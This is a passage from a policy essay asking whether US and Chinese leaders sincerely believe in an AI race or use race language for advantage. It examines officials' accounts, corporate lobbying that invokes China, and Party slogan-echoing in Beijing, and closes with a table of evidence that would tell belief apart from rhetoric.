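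Others, who did not work for Trump, have guessed at his beliefs from his public conduct. Colin Kahl, a Pentagon official under Biden, said in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment that he wasn't completely convinced Trump believed in his own first-term strategies of competing with great powers, though the people around him certainly did. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, a March 2026 interview, Sullivan says that Trump likes to escalate, win a concession and then calm things down.

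Trump's current advisers do not all accept the strong claim either. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". That is even blunter than David Sacks's post of August 2025. Krishnan used to be a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has campaigned against AI regulation, so his view also suits his former colleagues' interests.

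### What Chinese counterparts say

There are no comparable interviews with people who have left Xi Jinping's leadership. The nearest substitute is what foreigners hear in "Track II" dialogues, unofficial talks that usually bring together scholars, company staff and retired officials. In a comment on ChinaTalk's 2025 debate about AGI, a reader who had taken part in such talks on AI reported meeting "more skeptics than believers". The reader called this far from conclusive and didn't say who the sceptics were. Chinese participants also know that their remarks may reach Washington, so they have a reason to sound relaxed.

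Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published the Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained about the plan's opening line on a race for global dominance, because it made things harder for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. If so, those people had opponents at home who took the American talk of a race seriously. But one participant's complaint doesn't show whether any of those opponents were in the Politburo.

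Sullivan had better access, since he negotiated at length with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Chinese officials complain a great deal about the chip controls and call them containment. But he thinks China largely "buys its own hype" and expects to make enough good chips itself. When the host compared the controls to the American oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, Sullivan said he had seen no sign of that kind of desperation.

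Leaders who believed the strong claim and thought the controls were working would probably have been more desperate, so his account is modest evidence that China's leaders don't believe it. But he designed the controls, and his policy would look reckless if Beijing did see them as equivalent to an oil embargo, so he has a strong interest in the calmer interpretation.

Surveys could reduce the dependence on a few insiders' accounts. However, no known survey on this question has included Trump, Biden, Xi or their inner circles, and Politburo members would presumably give the official answer. Sullivan's view that Congress lacks a sense of urgency about AI is an impression based on bills, hearings and public statements. A useful survey of legislators or their staff would have to cover each claim separately, because almost everyone would agree that AI is important to national power, but fewer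 might agree that a country one year behind could never catch up.

### The China threat as a sales pitch

Researchers worried about race language before most politicians adopted it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, assess the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including less care over safety and a greater risk of conflict. They write that the language also reflects real changes in strategy, such as China's national goals and companies' competition for scarce researchers.

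Ó hÉigeartaigh took a harder line in a 2025 paper. Transformer quotes him calling the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. He also co-wrote The Wire China's essay arguing that China isn't racing to AGI, and the forthcoming paper on which Transformer based much of its article. All four sources partly reflect his view, so they aren't independent findings.

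There is strong evidence that companies use the race to get what they want. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The episode also shows that officials don't automatically believe what companies tell them.

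OpenAI made similar arguments in March 2025, when it sent the White House its suggestions for the AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, the document mentions China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. An AI company would want all of these even without competition from China, so the document is weak evidence of what OpenAI's executives believed, though it does show which argument they expected to work on Trump's advisers.

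Companies have used the same argument against regulation for years:

- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier he had been courting the Chinese government.
- In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".
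- In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race, while its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China.
- Leading the Future, a political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

Military suppliers have said that AI will decide wars and have used the threat from China to ask for more government spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but that was still only around 0.2% of its total request.

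Sacks told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Companies cite competition with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic says that America must restrict chip sales to stay ahead, while Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits its company, although Anthropic's could also lose it the goodwill of its chip suppliers.

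Trump's own officials suspect one another's allies of using competition with China for commercial advantage. According to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026), David Sacks asked in July 2026 whether Ball was proposing rules that would benefit OpenAI, after Ball predicted that the administration would eventually discourage the use of Chinese models by making it legally risky. Ball replied that he was predicting this policy and didn't think it was a good idea.

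Critics of race language have interests too. Edemilson Paraná's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, says that such language is "not politically neutral" and that each side's fear of falling behind makes both speed up. The argument is reasonable, but Beijing would also like Washington to drop the export controls that race language helps to justify. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, used to finance two of the research groups that influenced Biden's approach. That connection would normally discourage such criticism, so it is not an obvious reason to distrust Transformer's article.

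### Reasons to echo Beijing

Chinese companies and officials have different incentives because the Party leadership sets the slogans. After the Politburo mentioned general AI, Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced programmes for it, but according to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, their details mostly concerned health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars. Officials show loyalty by repeating the Party's phrase, so these programmes are almost no evidence that the officials behind them believe in AGI, or that Xi believes anything beyond the original phrase.

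State banks have a similar motive, since the officials at the launch of the Bank of China's AI programme came from the ministries that set industrial policy. Private founders also sometimes borrow the Party's language. Yan Junjie of MiniMax has compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the retreat of the 1930s that became the Party's founding legend.

Beijing's main AI programme, AI Plus, is about applications, so founders who talk about AGI aren't simply repeating official policy. A company that wanted only to please officials would talk about factories and hospitals. The founders' AGI talk is therefore somewhat better evidence of their own beliefs than a provincial plan is of an official's beliefs, though it also helps them recruit researchers and raise money.

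### When a useful belief is also sincere

People can sincerely hold a belief that they profit from. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI, then started a hedge fund that Transformer says manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres. He profits if others share his view. But he published the argument before he started the fund, and someone who expected AGI would have made much the same investments.

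A government's beliefs can also come from the people it hires. Ball advised anyone taking a policy job to develop their ideas beforehand, because there is no time to do so in office. Biden's White House hired people who already thought computing power was crucial, and Trump's hired investors who already thought the market should lead. Lobbying may have influenced those choices without making anyone lie, because the jobs went to people who sincerely held views that suited the president or his donors.

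Repetition can also change beliefs. Ball described a risk of "drifting from ground truth" in government, as the logic of the system gradually replaces outside facts. Before he started the job, he wrote himself a letter warning against it. A president who first calls AI a race because it pleases an audience will then hear his staff, donors and rivals say the same thing, and may be convinced within a year or two. His later decisions could then rest on a real belief, even though his early speeches did not.

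The same may have happened in Beijing with the belief that adoption will decide the contest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money, and that spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths. The belief is convenient for Chinese leaders because adoption is the part of the contest they are best placed to win, but it may also be correct and sincerely held.

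Some evidence would help to separate a sincere belief from a merely useful phrase.

| Evidence | More likely if the speaker believes it | More likely if the phrase is only useful |
|---|---|---|
| Records of private meetings | Officials discuss what would happen if the rival won | Officials discuss budgets, votes and contracts |
| A change in the size of the lead | The speaker's requests change too | The speaker makes the same requests for a new reason |
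| A policy that would help win the race but hurt the speaker | The speaker supports it | The speaker opposes it or redefines winning |
| Timing | The belief came before the job or investment | The belief appeared when it became profitable |

Historians may one day get the meeting records, including those of Sullivan's 2022 exercise, but probably not Xi's. For now, the most useful cases are ones where a government had to disappoint a powerful company. Biden's officials imposed the chip controls over Nvidia's objections, and Buchanan says that lobbying didn't overturn them. This is hard to explain if the officials talked about competition only as a favour to industry. Trump allowed the H200 sales that Nvidia wanted and described them as good for American jobs, so his decision doesn't show whether he was acting on a belief about the race or on the company's advice.
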